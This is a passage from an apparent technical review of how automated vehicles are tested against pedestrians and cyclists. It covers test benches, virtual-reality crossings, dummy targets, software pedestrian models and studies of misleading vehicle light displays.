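The Technische Universität (TU) Berlin keeps a real vehicle on a test bench, with its camera facing a screen that shows the virtual street. Otto (2024), in *Vehicle-in-the-Loop Testbed and Motion Laboratory*, also describes equipment for other sensors. One device gives the radar false echoes from up to eight objects, at distances of 2 to 300 m, and another imitates the signals of positioning satellites. Electric motors load the wheels and steering as a road would. Otto used the bench to run emergency-braking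 tests from Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, in which an adult or a child walks out from the near side of the road.

Sending the vehicle a message about a virtual pedestrian tests planning and braking but bypasses the cameras and lidar. Having the simulator render the pedestrian for those sensors also tests perception, but only as well as the rendering allows.

Each method might miss problems caused by reflective clothing. Kellerhoff (2026), in *Notbremsassistenten*, reports that the German motoring club ADAC tested emergency braking in the dark with dummies in high-visibility vests. Several systems reacted too late to the reflective strips, possibly because of how the camera captured the image or how the software recognised people. The same cars might have passed a test by radio message, because the message would have already labelled the pedestrian as a pedestrian. A rendered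 pedestrian would reveal the problem only if the simulator reproduced the glare of headlights on the strips and its effect on the camera, and an ordinary screen may not be bright enough to do that.

Rendering can also create problems. If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian on a screen, the fault may lie in the car or in the image, and engineers need to compare the result with a real track test to find out which. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) reports such a comparison from Berlin, in which an automated shuttle bus followed a cyclist along a straight line, around a circle and through a double lane change. The team ran each manoeuvre twice on a proving ground and twice on a test bench, where the cyclist rode a stationary bicycle and the bus followed an avatar. After the team allowed for differences in the cyclist's speed, the bus's paths were similar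 in both places, although a set-up error made the straight-line course on the bench too short.

The team also measured the delay the bench introduced. They filmed the cyclist and the bus's screen at 240 frames a second, and counted the frames between when the cyclist's arm became horizontal and when the avatar's did. The delay averaged 138 ms, with 89 ms for upward movements and 188 ms for downward ones. Handlebar turns took 225 ms to appear on the screen.

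In these trials the cyclist aimed for only 4.5 km/h. At that speed the bus would move 0.24 m during the 188 ms delay, while a car at 50 km/h would move 2.6 m. The agreement with the proving ground is therefore weak evidence that the bench would reproduce an emergency stop at city speed. The laboratory setup also causes this delay, since a real camera receives the light from a real cyclist almost at once, so a vehicle that brakes slightly too late on the bench might have stopped in time on a street.

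TU Berlin is now using the environment in VIRTUS, a three-year project with TU Chemnitz and a Fraunhofer institute. *Intelligente Fahrzeugtechnik soll Verletzungsrisiken für Fußgänger und Fahrradfahrer senken* (2026), a release from the German science news service idw, describes the software the partners are developing, which steers and brakes to reduce injuries when a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist has become unavoidable. An earlier project found that this approach worked in a purely virtual setting, and VIRTUS will test it with real people and realistic hardware.

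### A real person in the simulated street

When a person plays the pedestrian, the vehicle has to detect their avatar and respond, and the person has to see that response so they can change course. Otto describes trackers on the person's hands, feet, head and hips, and software that works out the position of the other joints.

The simulator must also run in real time. FHWA's simulation slowed to about 0.7 of real speed when the team switched on shared detection. The slowdown is harmless when everything is software, but a human participant would see the traffic in slow motion and have too much time to cross.

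Martín Serrano and colleagues, whose crosswalk study used a headset, point out that researchers can replay a recorded crossing to compare different sensors. One volunteer can therefore provide many perception tests. However, the replayed pedestrian cannot respond to the car. If a new sensor makes the car brake earlier, the avatar will still walk as the person did the first time.

A CAVE shows the virtual scene on screens around the participant instead of in a headset. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Next Generation of Pedestrian and Connected Vehicle In-the-loop Research*, used one with three screens around the participant and one on the floor. The participant wore light 3D glasses, which Wang and colleagues expected to cause less sickness than a headset. Pose-detection software located 33 points on the body so that the avatar could copy the participant's movements. The space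 measured 3 by 3 metres, so a participant could not walk all the way across a 3.5 m lane. Treadmills and walking on the spot avoid this limit but feel unlike ordinary walking, so researchers have to interpret the recorded walking speeds and safety margins with care.

Wang and colleagues connected the CAVE to a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, so that a real driver and a real pedestrian could meet on the same virtual street. They compared driving with no warning, driving with a warning about a pedestrian the driver could not see, and an automated vehicle with emergency braking.

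Other laboratories link more people in one simulation. DLR, the German Aerospace Center, can connect a pedestrian, a cyclist and up to three drivers. Vukojevic, Erdagi and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing and Testing the Safety of Non-Motorized Road Users*, built a virtual copy of a street in Newark, Delaware, for a system that can connect a driver, a cyclist and a pedestrian. They used it to test warnings between vehicles and pedestrians and, separately, to study conflicts between a driver and a cyclist taking part at the same time.

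Linked simulators are useful for studying how two people negotiate, because neither follows a script. When a person is driving, the simulators test the warning and the driver's response to it, but not automated driving. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* notes that the DLR laboratory also has no real vehicle, sensors or brakes. The linked Berlin benches were designed to address that limitation.

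Delay is a bigger problem when participants are further apart. *CARLAverse* (Rebling, Nenninger and Kriesten, 2026) presents an open-source system that links driving, cycling and pedestrian simulators, which can be at different institutions. A steering wheel that pushes back realistically may need up to 1,000 updates a second, too many to send to a distant server and back. CARLAverse therefore uses a computer beside each participant to calculate their movement and the forces they feel, and a central server to handle the shared traffic.

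This keeps the steering wheel responsive, but data about the other participant still has to cross the network. If that takes 100 ms, the pedestrian sees a car travelling at 50 km/h 1.4 m behind its current position on the driver's computer, so the gap looks 0.1 s longer than it is. That is a small part of a 4-second gap but could decide whether a near miss counts as a collision, so researchers need to record what each participant saw and when. Rebling and colleagues leave detailed measurements of synchronisation to other publications.

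### A dummy on a programmable platform

The alternative is to put a real object in front of a real car. In October 2025, Virginia Tech and AstaZero, a Swedish proving ground, tested an automated Ford F-150 pickup on a closed road in Blacksburg, Virginia. As the truck began to turn left at an intersection, a low motorised platform carried a pedestrian dummy into its path. AstaZero's open-source control software coordinated the dummy with the truck, so the team could repeat the encounter and change one variable at a time. The truck stopped in time on multiple runs.

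Here the cameras, brakes and road are real, and no one has to render anything. ADAC found the problem with reflective clothing by using dummies, which physically reflect headlights. The Virginia road can also produce real rain and fog, which attracted AstaZero because its own test road is dry.

A dummy still has to resemble a person closely enough for each sensor, and it cannot react to the truck as a person would. Each run also uses a full-size vehicle in real time, so a team can try far fewer variations than in software. The Blacksburg runs demonstrated a method but did not establish a failure rate. According to Virginia Tech, companies often direct the safety testing of self-driving vehicles and tailor it to their own models, and the two partners hope to develop a standard procedure that works for any of them.

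## How are software pedestrians made to behave like people?

The simplest software pedestrians cross the road in the same way whatever the vehicle does. More elaborate ones respond to the gap in traffic, and may hesitate or turn back. Programmers can fix the path in advance, use a formula for the chance that someone crosses, model how a person sees and decides, copy recorded traffic, or train a program to cause collisions.

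### Scripted walkers

*A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users* simulates the pedestrian dummy used in European safety tests. The simulated pedestrian is a point that accelerates to 1.8 m/s along a set path, surrounded by a circle of 0.5 m radius that represents the body. A car approaching at 54 km/h, which could detect the pedestrian only within 20 m, hit it. With a radio warning, the car began to slow about a second earlier and avoided the pedestrian. Both runs used the same pedestrian, so the warning must have prevented the collision. A scripted pedestrian is enough for this kind of detection and braking test.

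The walker built into the CARLA simulator is only slightly freer. Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control*, explain that the tester gives it a destination and a top speed, and the simulator moves it along a path and around nearby obstacles. The walker does not predict where a vehicle will be or judge whether a gap is long enough. In their trials with CARLA's own driving program, the walker usually crossed first even when the car was only 6 s away, and the car braked sharply in more than 80% of those runs. With a human-like pedestrian, sharp braking stayed below 20%. Each condition had only 20 runs, so these percentages are rough.

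Predictable pedestrians can also make a vehicle look safer than it is. *HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025) gave pedestrians in the CARLA simulator 4,730 movements recorded from real people. Three driving programs that had few or no collisions on CARLA's standard benchmark had up to 7.43 per kilometre on HABIT's, and braked unnecessarily in up to 33% of cases. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that such programs come to rely on pedestrians who cross in a straight line or yield predictably. HABIT's benchmark also uses different routes, weather and crowds, so the movements may not explain the whole increase. The recorded movements are still a kind of script. The simulator reroutes these pedestrians around walls and parked cars, but lets them collide with moving cars.

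### Gap-acceptance formulas

The next step is to make crossing depend on the gap. A common choice is the logistic formula:

P(cross) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − c)))

Here t is the gap in seconds, c is the critical gap, and k sets how sharply the probability rises around c. Suppose c is 4.5 s and k is 1.5 per second (both figures are invented). For a gap of 4 s, e^(0.75) is 2.12, so the probability is 1 ÷ 3.12, or 32%. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the pedestrian sets off if the number is below 0.32. If an external display shortens the critical gap to 4 s, the probability rises to 50%.

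| Gap | Chance of crossing, critical gap 4.5 s | Chance of crossing, critical gap 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 5% | 10% |
| 3.5 s | 18% | 32% |
| 4.5 s | 50% | 68% |
| 5.5 s | 82% | 90% |
| 6.5 s | 95% | 98% |

Researchers estimate c and k from observed decisions and can add terms for the vehicle's speed or the time spent waiting. The resulting model is fast to compute and easy to inspect.

Colley, Czymmeck and colleagues (2024) use a simpler formula in *PedSUMO* to simulate whole cities. They start with a base probability that someone will walk out in front of an automated vehicle that has priority, and multiply it by factors for waiting time, street width, vehicle size and so on. With an invented base of 20%, a factor of 1.5 for a long wait and 0.8 for a wide street, the probability is 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 24%. They ran 125 combinations of settings in each of four cities, varying how many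 vehicles were automated and how many had external displays. They admit that some of the numbers may be "educated guesses", because many studies report that a factor matters but not how large its effect is.

Once a PedSUMO pedestrian starts crossing, it ignores all vehicles until it reaches the other side. Gap-acceptance formulas generally share this limitation, since they cover the decision to cross but not what happens if the person changes their mind partway across.

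### Evidence that builds up to a decision

A logistic formula gives the chance that someone goes, but not how long they take to make up their mind. Evidence-accumulation models cover both. At each moment the simulated pedestrian makes a noisy estimate of how worthwhile it is to go. The model adds this to a running total in which older estimates fade, and the pedestrian moves when the total passes a threshold. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, use this rule, shown here without its random noise:

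new total = (1 − Δt/T) × old total + (Δt/T) × present value

Δt is the time between updates, and T sets how slowly the total changes. Suppose Δt is 0.1 s, T is 1 s, standing still is worth 0 and the threshold is 0.5. If going is worth 0.9, the pedestrian sets off after 0.8 s. If a doubtful gap makes going worth only 0.6, the pedestrian hesitates for 1.8 s before setting off. At 0.4, the pedestrian never goes unless noise pushes the total over the threshold.

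Markkula and colleagues made this rule part of a larger theory-based model, a predecessor of the September 2026 model described below. They began with five things drivers and pedestrians do around each other. Drivers sometimes speed up to claim priority, or brake harder than necessary to encourage someone to cross. Pedestrians hesitate in front of both yielding and non-yielding cars, and they often start to cross before a yielding car has fully stopped.

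The team then combined psychological theories until the model reproduced all five behaviors. A version that looked only half a second ahead reproduced two. To reproduce the drivers' signals, the model also had to look further ahead and estimate how the other person would respond to its actions. It produced all five, including hesitation in front of a car that was not yielding, only when the pedestrian's perception was noisy. A pedestrian is as likely to overestimate the car's arrival time as to underestimate it, but overestimating can be fatal while underestimating only wastes time, so the cautious response is to slow down.

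Markkula and colleagues compared the model with 7,200 crossing trials by 60 people in a CAVE. Participants tended to cross either early or when a yielding car had almost stopped. Only versions of the model that accumulated evidence and combined successive noisy observations predicted this pattern. The team used these results to choose the final version, so the stronger test is a second experiment, in which 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian 1,280 times in linked simulators. The model was not fitted to the second set of results, but it predicted well how the timing and a zebra crossing affected who went first. Both experiments took place on virtual streets, so they would not show whether people behave differently on real ones.

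Markkula and colleagues warn that realistic models for testing automated vehicles in general traffic are "not within easy reach". Their own model covers one driver and one pedestrian, and some versions of it got stuck at a standstill.

### A pedestrian that learns to cross

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, September 2026) presents a model that learns to cross the road by trial and error. The model is based on computational rationality, the theory that people do as well as they can with limited perception and limited bodies. The researchers therefore specified the limits and the goals, and the model learned how to behave within them.

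The simulated pedestrian perceives only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 m away. It judges distance from a height of 1.6 m, with a random error in the viewing angle. The same error in angle produces a distance error about nine times as large at 60 m as at 20 m. A filter combines successive observations to estimate each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration.

Every 0.3 s the pedestrian chooses one of four actions: stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s. A new action starts after a further delay averaging 0.35 s. If a car changes speed just after one decision, the pedestrian takes about 0.65 s to respond, and a car at 50 km/h travels 9 m in that time.

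During training, the program earns and loses points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching the other side | +40 |
| Collision | −120 |
| Each 0.1 s that passes | −0.02 |
| Coming within 3 m of a vehicle | −3 |
| Running | −0.5 |
| Stepping back | −0.1 |
| Each 1% of the crossing completed | +0.05 |

These values determine how much risk the pedestrian takes. It loses 2 points by waiting 10 s, and a collision leaves it 160 points worse off than a successful crossing. On those two figures alone, the pedestrian should accept a collision risk of up to 2/160, or 1 in 80, to save 10 s, which hardly anyone would knowingly do on a real road. The training method also discounts later rewards, which further discourages waiting.

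The pedestrian trained in CARLA at randomly chosen crosswalks on roads with two or four lanes, among 35 to 45 vehicles with target speeds of 20 to 50 km/h. Each attempt lasted up to 60 s. The vehicles obeyed traffic lights, which the pedestrian could not see, but did not yield to pedestrians. If they had yielded, the pedestrian might have learned to walk out and let them stop.

Wang, Ebel and colleagues then looked for ten behaviours known from studies of real pedestrians. In 6,000 simulated crossings, denser traffic made the pedestrian hesitate more, turn back more often and more often cross in stages. It also ran slightly more, but the statistical evidence for this was weak. In controlled trials, it accepted more gaps when the car would take longer to arrive and, for the same arrival time, when the car was faster. It also sometimes refused a gap at first but accepted it after waiting. Nobody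 had programmed these responses individually. They mostly match human behaviour in direction but not in exact timing.

The team also counted how the crossings ended:

| Setting | Crossed | Did not cross within 60 s | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training map | 82.3% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Unseen map, no further training | 82.1% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| Unseen map, after further training | 86.3% | 5.5% | 8.2% |

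CARLA's own walker had a collision in 23.3% of 2,000 runs on the training map. The new pedestrian had far fewer, and most of its skill carried over to a new map. But it still had a collision in 7.5% of crossings, or about one in 13. A real person who crossed four roads a day at that rate would have about two collisions a week. The simulated traffic never yields to pedestrians, which makes it harder to cross than most real traffic and may explain part of the high rate.

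Wang, Ebel and colleagues acknowledge that the collision rate is too high, but treat the improvement over CARLA's walker as a sign that their model is closer to human behaviour. This is weak evidence, because a pedestrian who never left the kerb would have no collisions. The changes in the model's behaviour as traffic varies are better evidence.

Another experiment may matter more for cooperative vehicles. The team moved the pedestrian to slower, lighter traffic in which vehicles often yielded. After further training, it ran and stepped back less and was more likely to walk straight across. A pedestrian trained only among cars that never yield might be too wary to test a vehicle that does. Even the retrained pedestrian perceives only how vehicles move, so it cannot respond to an external display. The model also omits groups, eye contact and jaywalking, so it would not have covered the crossing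 in Tempe, which was away from any crosswalk.

### Models learned from recorded traffic

Researchers can train a program to reproduce what real people did instead of setting its goals by hand. For *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) started with 336 encounters, filmed by drones, in which a vehicle and a pedestrian came within 5 s of a collision. They trained a simulated driver and a simulated pedestrian together on these encounters, then trained both further in the CARLA simulator while still using the real examples. This produced 198,157 new encounters, about 590 for every real one, all involving a car turning right at one of two intersections.

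To test the method, Pu and colleagues held back 67 of the real encounters. The model's simulated paths differed from the real ones by 7 cm on average. The best of five rival methods, trained on the same recordings, had an error of 82 cm, although the team had to rebuild four of the five from published descriptions. People with a background in transport also watched animations viewed from above and rated their realism on a five-point scale. After excluding seven erratic or undiscriminating raters, the team had 44 sets of scores. The generated encounters scored within 0.01 of the real ones, and CARLA's standard traffic scored about 1.6 lower.

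Training on more than 200 encounters brought little improvement, so Pu and colleagues conclude that 336 are enough. That may be true for the usual ways of avoiding a collision, but not for unusual ones. If nobody in the 336 encounters drops a bag and turns back for it, then by the 3/n rule this could still happen in up to 1 in 112 such encounters, and practice in the simulator can't show how often people really do it.

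Software pedestrians can closely match recorded paths and still not behave like people. Markkula and colleagues point to analyses in which models trained on recorded paths did not always interact as people do. Recorded traffic is most useful for reproducing common reactions at places similar to those where it was filmed.

### Pedestrians trained to cause collisions

An adversarial pedestrian is trained to collide with vehicles instead of avoiding them. *Generation of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes a "suicidal pedestrian" that Yuhang Yang developed for a master's thesis. The program is rewarded for colliding with an automated vehicle, and in one version for doing so at high speed. It can start anywhere and move freely, and it exposed wrong decisions by two driving programs. In *Using Collision Momentum in Deep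 Reinforcement Learning Based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling*, Chen, Yurtsever and Redmill (2023) also aimed for severe collisions, because realistic pedestrians rarely create the extreme situations in which some faults appear.

Some collisions don't reveal a fault. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs 12 m to stop, even if it reacts at once, so no software could stop it in time if someone jumped out 5 m ahead. Researchers therefore have to check whether a good driver could have avoided the person.

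Some of the weaknesses found in simulation also appear in real vehicles, however. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes restaging a generated scenario 15 times with a real vehicle on a closed road. A pedestrian suddenly emerged from behind an obstruction, and the vehicle failed to react in time in 73.3% of the tests, although the researchers had limited its speed.

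Wang, Dogar and colleagues searched for bad timing instead of bizarre behaviour. They drew 100 simulated people from Markkula and colleagues' model, who differed in how they perceived, decided and walked. For each person, they searched for the moment to start the encounter that gave the shortest post-encroachment time. That time fell below 1.5 s for eight of the 100, and only in some of their runs. Such cases are more plausible than a suicidal pedestrian, but 8% is not an accident rate, because the search chose the worst timing for each person.

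### How often does a weakness matter?

To estimate the risk on a street, engineers need two quantities for each kind of behaviour:

risk per crossing = sum of (how often the behaviour occurs × chance of a collision when it does)

Adversarial tests help estimate how often the car hits a pedestrian who behaves in a certain way, but not how often pedestrians behave that way. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van in 1 of every 10,000 crossings, and the car hits the child in a tenth of those cases. In 1 of every 10 million crossings, someone turns and runs straight at the car, and the car always hits them. The first case causes 100 times as many collisions, even though the second looks worse in a test.

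A realistic model could supply the frequencies, but only if it is right about behaviour that researchers have seldom observed. Either the logistic curve above, with a critical gap of 4.5 s, or a normal distribution with the same centre and spread could describe how people choose gaps. The two differ by less than 3 percentage points between 2.5 and 6.5 s, so a modest experiment could hardly distinguish them. For a gap of 1 s, when a car at 50 km/h is only 14 m away, the logistic curve predicts that 5 people in 1,000 would step out, and the normal curve predicts 2. Using the logistic curve instead of the normal one could therefore more than double an estimate of serious collisions, even if the data did not show which was right.

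The encounters that Pu and colleagues generated do not show how often such events happen in real traffic either, because the team kept only those that came within 5 s of a collision. In Argoverse 2, a set of recordings from six US cities, about a quarter of the encounters came that close.

### The circularity problem

Developers can use a software pedestrian both to improve a vehicle and to test it, and Pu and colleagues recommend theirs for both. But a vehicle improved this way may adapt to the model's mistakes. If simulated pedestrians always stepped back from a car that kept coming, the driving software could learn not to brake for them. Tests with the same pedestrians would not reveal that the vehicle also fails to brake for a real person who keeps walking.

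The experiment by Wang, Dogar and colleagues shows how the choice of pedestrian can affect a comparison. They adjusted the distance at which CARLA's driving program begins an emergency stop, using three groups of pedestrians in turn: the eight risky cases from their search, the same number of random cases from the same model, and a rule-based jaywalker that might dash, freeze or retreat. They then tested every version on the 100 worst-timed encounters from the human-like model. The margin here is the post-encroachment time:

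| Car adjusted on | Mean margin | Smallest margin | Runs with sharp braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky human-like cases | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like cases | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Wang, Dogar and colleagues conclude that tuning with the jaywalker made the car over-cautious. The car did brake sharply more often, but the other two tuned cars had an advantage because the test used the same pedestrian model as their tuning and included the eight risky cases. The jaywalker-tuned car was the only one of the three to face an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian. It still kept every margin above the team's limit of 1.5 s, with an average delay of a quarter of a second. The researchers did not report how the other two would have handled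 the jaywalker.

One remedy is to test with a held-out model, one the developers did not use for tuning. *nuPlan-R* (2025) did something similar with simulated traffic, replacing cars that followed a fixed rule with cars that had learned from data. A driving program based on the same rule fell from 72.4 to 70.8 points on one set of scenarios and from 62.3 to 57.5 on another. The program may have had an advantage when the other cars followed its rule, or the new traffic may have been harder. In *Driving is a Game* (2025), however, a different driving program showed much the same pattern of results with both kinds of traffic.

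A held-out pedestrian model helps only if its assumptions differ from those of the models already used. Wang, Ebel and colleagues took their treatment of noisy distance judgements from earlier work by Markkula and others, so a vehicle that passed tests with both groups' simulated pedestrians could still depend on an error the two models share.

Researchers can check software pedestrians against recorded near-misses without relying on another model. *Identifying and Extracting Pedestrian Behavior in Critical Traffic Situations* (Schachner, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to find near-misses automatically in camera observations of real traffic. Researchers can then see whether a software pedestrian reacts as the real one did, as Pu and colleagues did with their 67 held-back encounters. That sample is small, so a reaction that appears in none of the 67 could still occur in about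 4% of such encounters. The recordings also cannot show how people would respond to a new vehicle that brakes or signals differently.

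## Which human failures have virtual crossings exposed?

Participants in virtual crossings have trusted a light that was wrong and taken one car's signal as permission to cross in front of another.

Most of these experiments compare two conditions, such as a display switched on or off, so they need only relative validity. A percentage or a gap in seconds measured in a single condition needs absolute validity, so it is less certain.

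### A reliable light that fails

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested what people do when a display that has always been right gives a wrong signal. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 each completed 50 trials in a CAVE at the University of Leeds. They stood beside a single lane 4.19 m wide, and an automated car came round a blind corner at 48 km/h. A pulsing white band of light around the car meant it was giving way. When the light was off, the car sometimes stopped and sometimes drove on.

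In the first 36 trials, the light came on 18 times, and the car gave way each time. In trial 37, the light came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car kept its speed. It would arrive in 2.8 s, and crossing the lane at 1.4 m/s takes 3 s. When the car passed, 19 of the 53 people in the analysis (36%) were on the road. Some had walked more than a metre into the lane, and the car hit them.

Before this, each of the same 53 people had 12 encounters with a car that did not stop, always with its light off. They were on the road as the car passed in only 4 of these 636 encounters. The car drove the same way in both cases, so the light probably made the difference.

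The researchers considered it unrealistic to walk out repeatedly in front of cars that were not stopping, so they left out seven other people who did this. That makes the contrast look sharper than it should. If those seven spread their risky crossings evenly over the session, including them would raise the figure for the unlit car from under 1% to about 8%, still far below 36%. They may also not have treated a virtual car as a threat, so leaving them out removes some of the evidence on whether participants are less cautious in a simulator.

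The 36% is not a forecast for real streets. With 53 people, the true figure could be between about 24% and 49% through chance alone. The consent form told participants that a lit band meant the car was yielding, and the simulator had no sound, so nobody could hear that the car was not slowing. The team had also made the light brighter after people in a pilot test missed it. Pedestrians without instructions might trust such a light less, or not notice it.

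Kaleefathullah and colleagues also varied when the light came on. For about half of the participants, it normally came on 1 s before the car began to brake, and for the rest 1 s after. The early light led people to cross sooner. At the first failure, however, similar shares of the two groups were on the road (10 of 28 people in the early group and 9 of 25 in the late group), although the researchers had expected more in the early group. When the light failed again after 12 more normal trials, nobody in the early group was on the road, compared with five people in the late group. The researchers suggest that the early group had learned to wait and check that the car was slowing, while the late group had too little time to do so. They want the experiment repeated, and five people are weak evidence for choosing when a light should come on.

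The same failure could happen on a street with no faulty equipment, if a car turned on its light for someone further down the road. Pedestrians already make this mistake with ordinary cars that slow for some other reason. Kaleefathullah and colleagues propose teaching people that the light may not be meant for them. Education may not be enough, since five people stepped out again shortly after experiencing a failure. The researchers also expect automatic emergency braking to reduce the harm, depending on how early the car can predict that someone will step out.

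Running this test with a real car would have meant driving at 48 km/h towards people who had learned that the light meant the car would stop, and nineteen of them would have been on the road.

None of the participants in the Leeds experiment was over 35. Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, compared 19 people aged 18 to 40 with 17 aged 65 or over. Both groups watched videos of a car approaching through a car park at 15 km/h with a light display added to its windscreen. Their ratings of the display rose while it matched the car's movements and fell after it had contradicted them several times. The older group rated it more highly throughout. The participants watched a monitor and did not cross, so the ratings do not show whether older people would also be more likely to step out, but they are a reason to repeat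 the Leeds experiment with older participants. Hensch and colleagues conclude that a display must agree with what the car is doing, and that people need help learning how far to trust it.

### "Walk" from the wrong car

Pedestrians crossing a two-lane street have more than one signal to trust. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people aged 20 to 28 wear eye-tracking headsets and cross in front of two streams of automated cars. The cars drove at 14.4 km/h, 4 s apart. In each of the 18 trials, the cars in one lane gave way and those in the other did not. Some cars displayed an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"), some described what they were doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), and some had no display.

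Ye and colleagues counted a participant as misled if they spent less time looking at the cars that were not stopping, and also less time waiting for them, than in similar trials where the yielding cars had no display.

| Lane that gave way | Display on cars that kept going | Misled by "Walk" | Misled by "Braking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | None | 24 of 45 | 5 of 45 |
| Far | "Stop" | 21 of 45 | 5 of 45 |
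| Far | "Driving" | 4 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Near | None | 19 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Near | "Stop" | 2 of 45 | 14 of 45 |
| Near | "Driving" | 2 of 45 | 13 of 45 |

A "Walk" display on a car in the far lane misled about half of the participants, even when the nearer car displayed "Stop" and was not going to stop. Participants still rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying than the descriptions, so a team that had only asked people which display they liked would have chosen the one that performed worse in this test.

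Descriptions were not always safer, however. When cars in the near lane gave way and those in the far lane had displays, "Braking" misled more people than "Walk" did. The results do not support a general rule that cars should describe their actions and never instruct pedestrians. Ye and colleagues ask designers to make messages clear and consistent from one car to the next.

People misled in this sense by a far-lane car were not necessarily hit, but in the team's statistical model they had about five times the odds of a serious conflict in the near lane, defined as clearing the car's path less than 1.5 s before it arrived. The displays also reduced this margin overall, from an average of 2.6 s when no car had a display to averages between 1.2 and 2.0 s in all eight combinations with at least one. The exact values depend on the slow speed of the virtual traffic.

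With real cars, the researchers would have needed one stream that did not stop for people while the other displayed "Walk".

### Reading the driver and the driving

Pedestrians also judge a car by its driver, who in an automated car may be looking elsewhere or absent. The British headset study of this question, which the U.S. Department of Transportation summarised in 2022, had 20 people cross a single lane between two vehicles that were 3.5 or 5.5 s apart. The second vehicle was automated, and its driver looked attentive, looked distracted or was absent. The vehicle stopped 2.5 m before the crossing in half of the trials and continued at 30 km/h in the rest.

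The findings listed in the summary do not support the headline claim that pedestrians had a smaller safety margin when there was no driver. They link smaller margins to the shorter gap between the vehicles, which is unsurprising. The only effect listed for the driver is that people felt less at risk when the driver looked attentive.

The effect on feelings could still matter. An attentive face is reassuring, but if the software is driving, the face is little evidence of whether the car will stop. The department's summary calls for research on how such cars should communicate when the person at the wheel is busy with something else. The gap and whether the car yielded influenced crossing most, so early, obvious braking may help more than any display.

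Researchers can study some pedestrian behavior around driverless cars on a real street. Jayaraman and colleagues describe a team that hid the driver inside a car-seat costume so that the car looked empty. But even with a hidden driver, it would be unsafe to invite people to cross in a 3.5 s gap in front of a car that will not slow down.

Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, varied how the car drove and whether the crosswalk had a traffic signal. Thirty people, nearly all of them students, wore a headset and walked on a treadmill that allowed steps in any direction. Their task was to carry three numbered balls across a two-lane street, one at a time. This made them cross six times in each condition without drawing attention to how they crossed. The cars had nobody inside and approached at 56 km/h, in one of three styles:

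| Driving style | Distance at which the car reacted | Space left when stopped | Hardest braking | Distance needed to stop from 56 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 50 m | 3 m | 3 m/s² | 41 m |
| Normal | 30 m | 2 m | 5 m/s² | 24 m |
| Aggressive | 10 m | 1 m | 8 m/s² | 15 m |

The last column is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. Jayaraman and colleagues report that the cars always stopped for someone on the road. But by these figures, a real car in the aggressive style could not stop in time from full speed if it reacted only at 10 m, so it would be irresponsible to drive one towards volunteers.

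Participants trusted the cars less when they found the driving more aggressive, and trusted them more where there was a traffic signal. Aggressive driving also reduced trust less where there was a signal. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that people expect an automated car to stop at a red light however it drives. Every car in the study did stop at red, but the same expectation would be dangerous with a car that failed to recognise the light.

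When pedestrians trusted the cars more, they stepped out closer to approaching cars and jaywalked more. They also waited longer, which the researchers had not expected. Trust had no clear link to walking speed. While crossing in front of cars driving in the normal or aggressive style, people who trusted the cars more spent less time looking at them. These results compare the same people under different conditions, so they depend little on whether 56 km/h feels realistic in a headset.

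Jayaraman and colleagues propose that a vehicle could estimate pedestrians' trust from where they look. It could then drive more aggressively to make pedestrians wary if they seemed too trusting, and more defensively if they seemed nervous. The evidence is too weak to support this, because the correlations between trust and looking at approaching cars while crossing were no stronger than −0.34. Trust therefore accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in looking.

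Comparing driving styles gives the opposite pattern. Participants spent 25% of their looking time on approaching cars when the cars drove defensively, the style they trusted most, and 13% when the cars drove aggressively. This may be because the defensive cars slowed down earlier and so stayed in view longer. If a car's software inferred distrust from longer looking, cautious driving could therefore produce a false reading. Driving aggressively towards people who are not looking also creates the danger it is supposed to prevent, so braking early and gently is a safer use of the findings.

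### Signals meant for someone else

A display on the front of a car is visible to everyone ahead of it, but the car may be giving way to only one of them. Most experiments have just one pedestrian, so nobody can mistake a signal meant for someone else as their own. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Another Pedestrian Matter?*, put two real people into the same virtual street, a copy of part of Amsterdam's Marineterrein. It is a shared space, where no markings or signs establish who goes first. Each participant physically walked and saw the other as an avatar with a head and shoulders.

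The two people stood 4 m apart, far enough not to feel like a group but close enough that a signal could apply to both. A car approached from 30 m away at 15 km/h and stopped 3 m short of the nearer person. The car either had no display, showed a green pedestrian sign on its windscreen, or projected a green zebra crossing onto the road. Any display came on when the car was 5.6 m from the nearer person and 9.6 m from the other.

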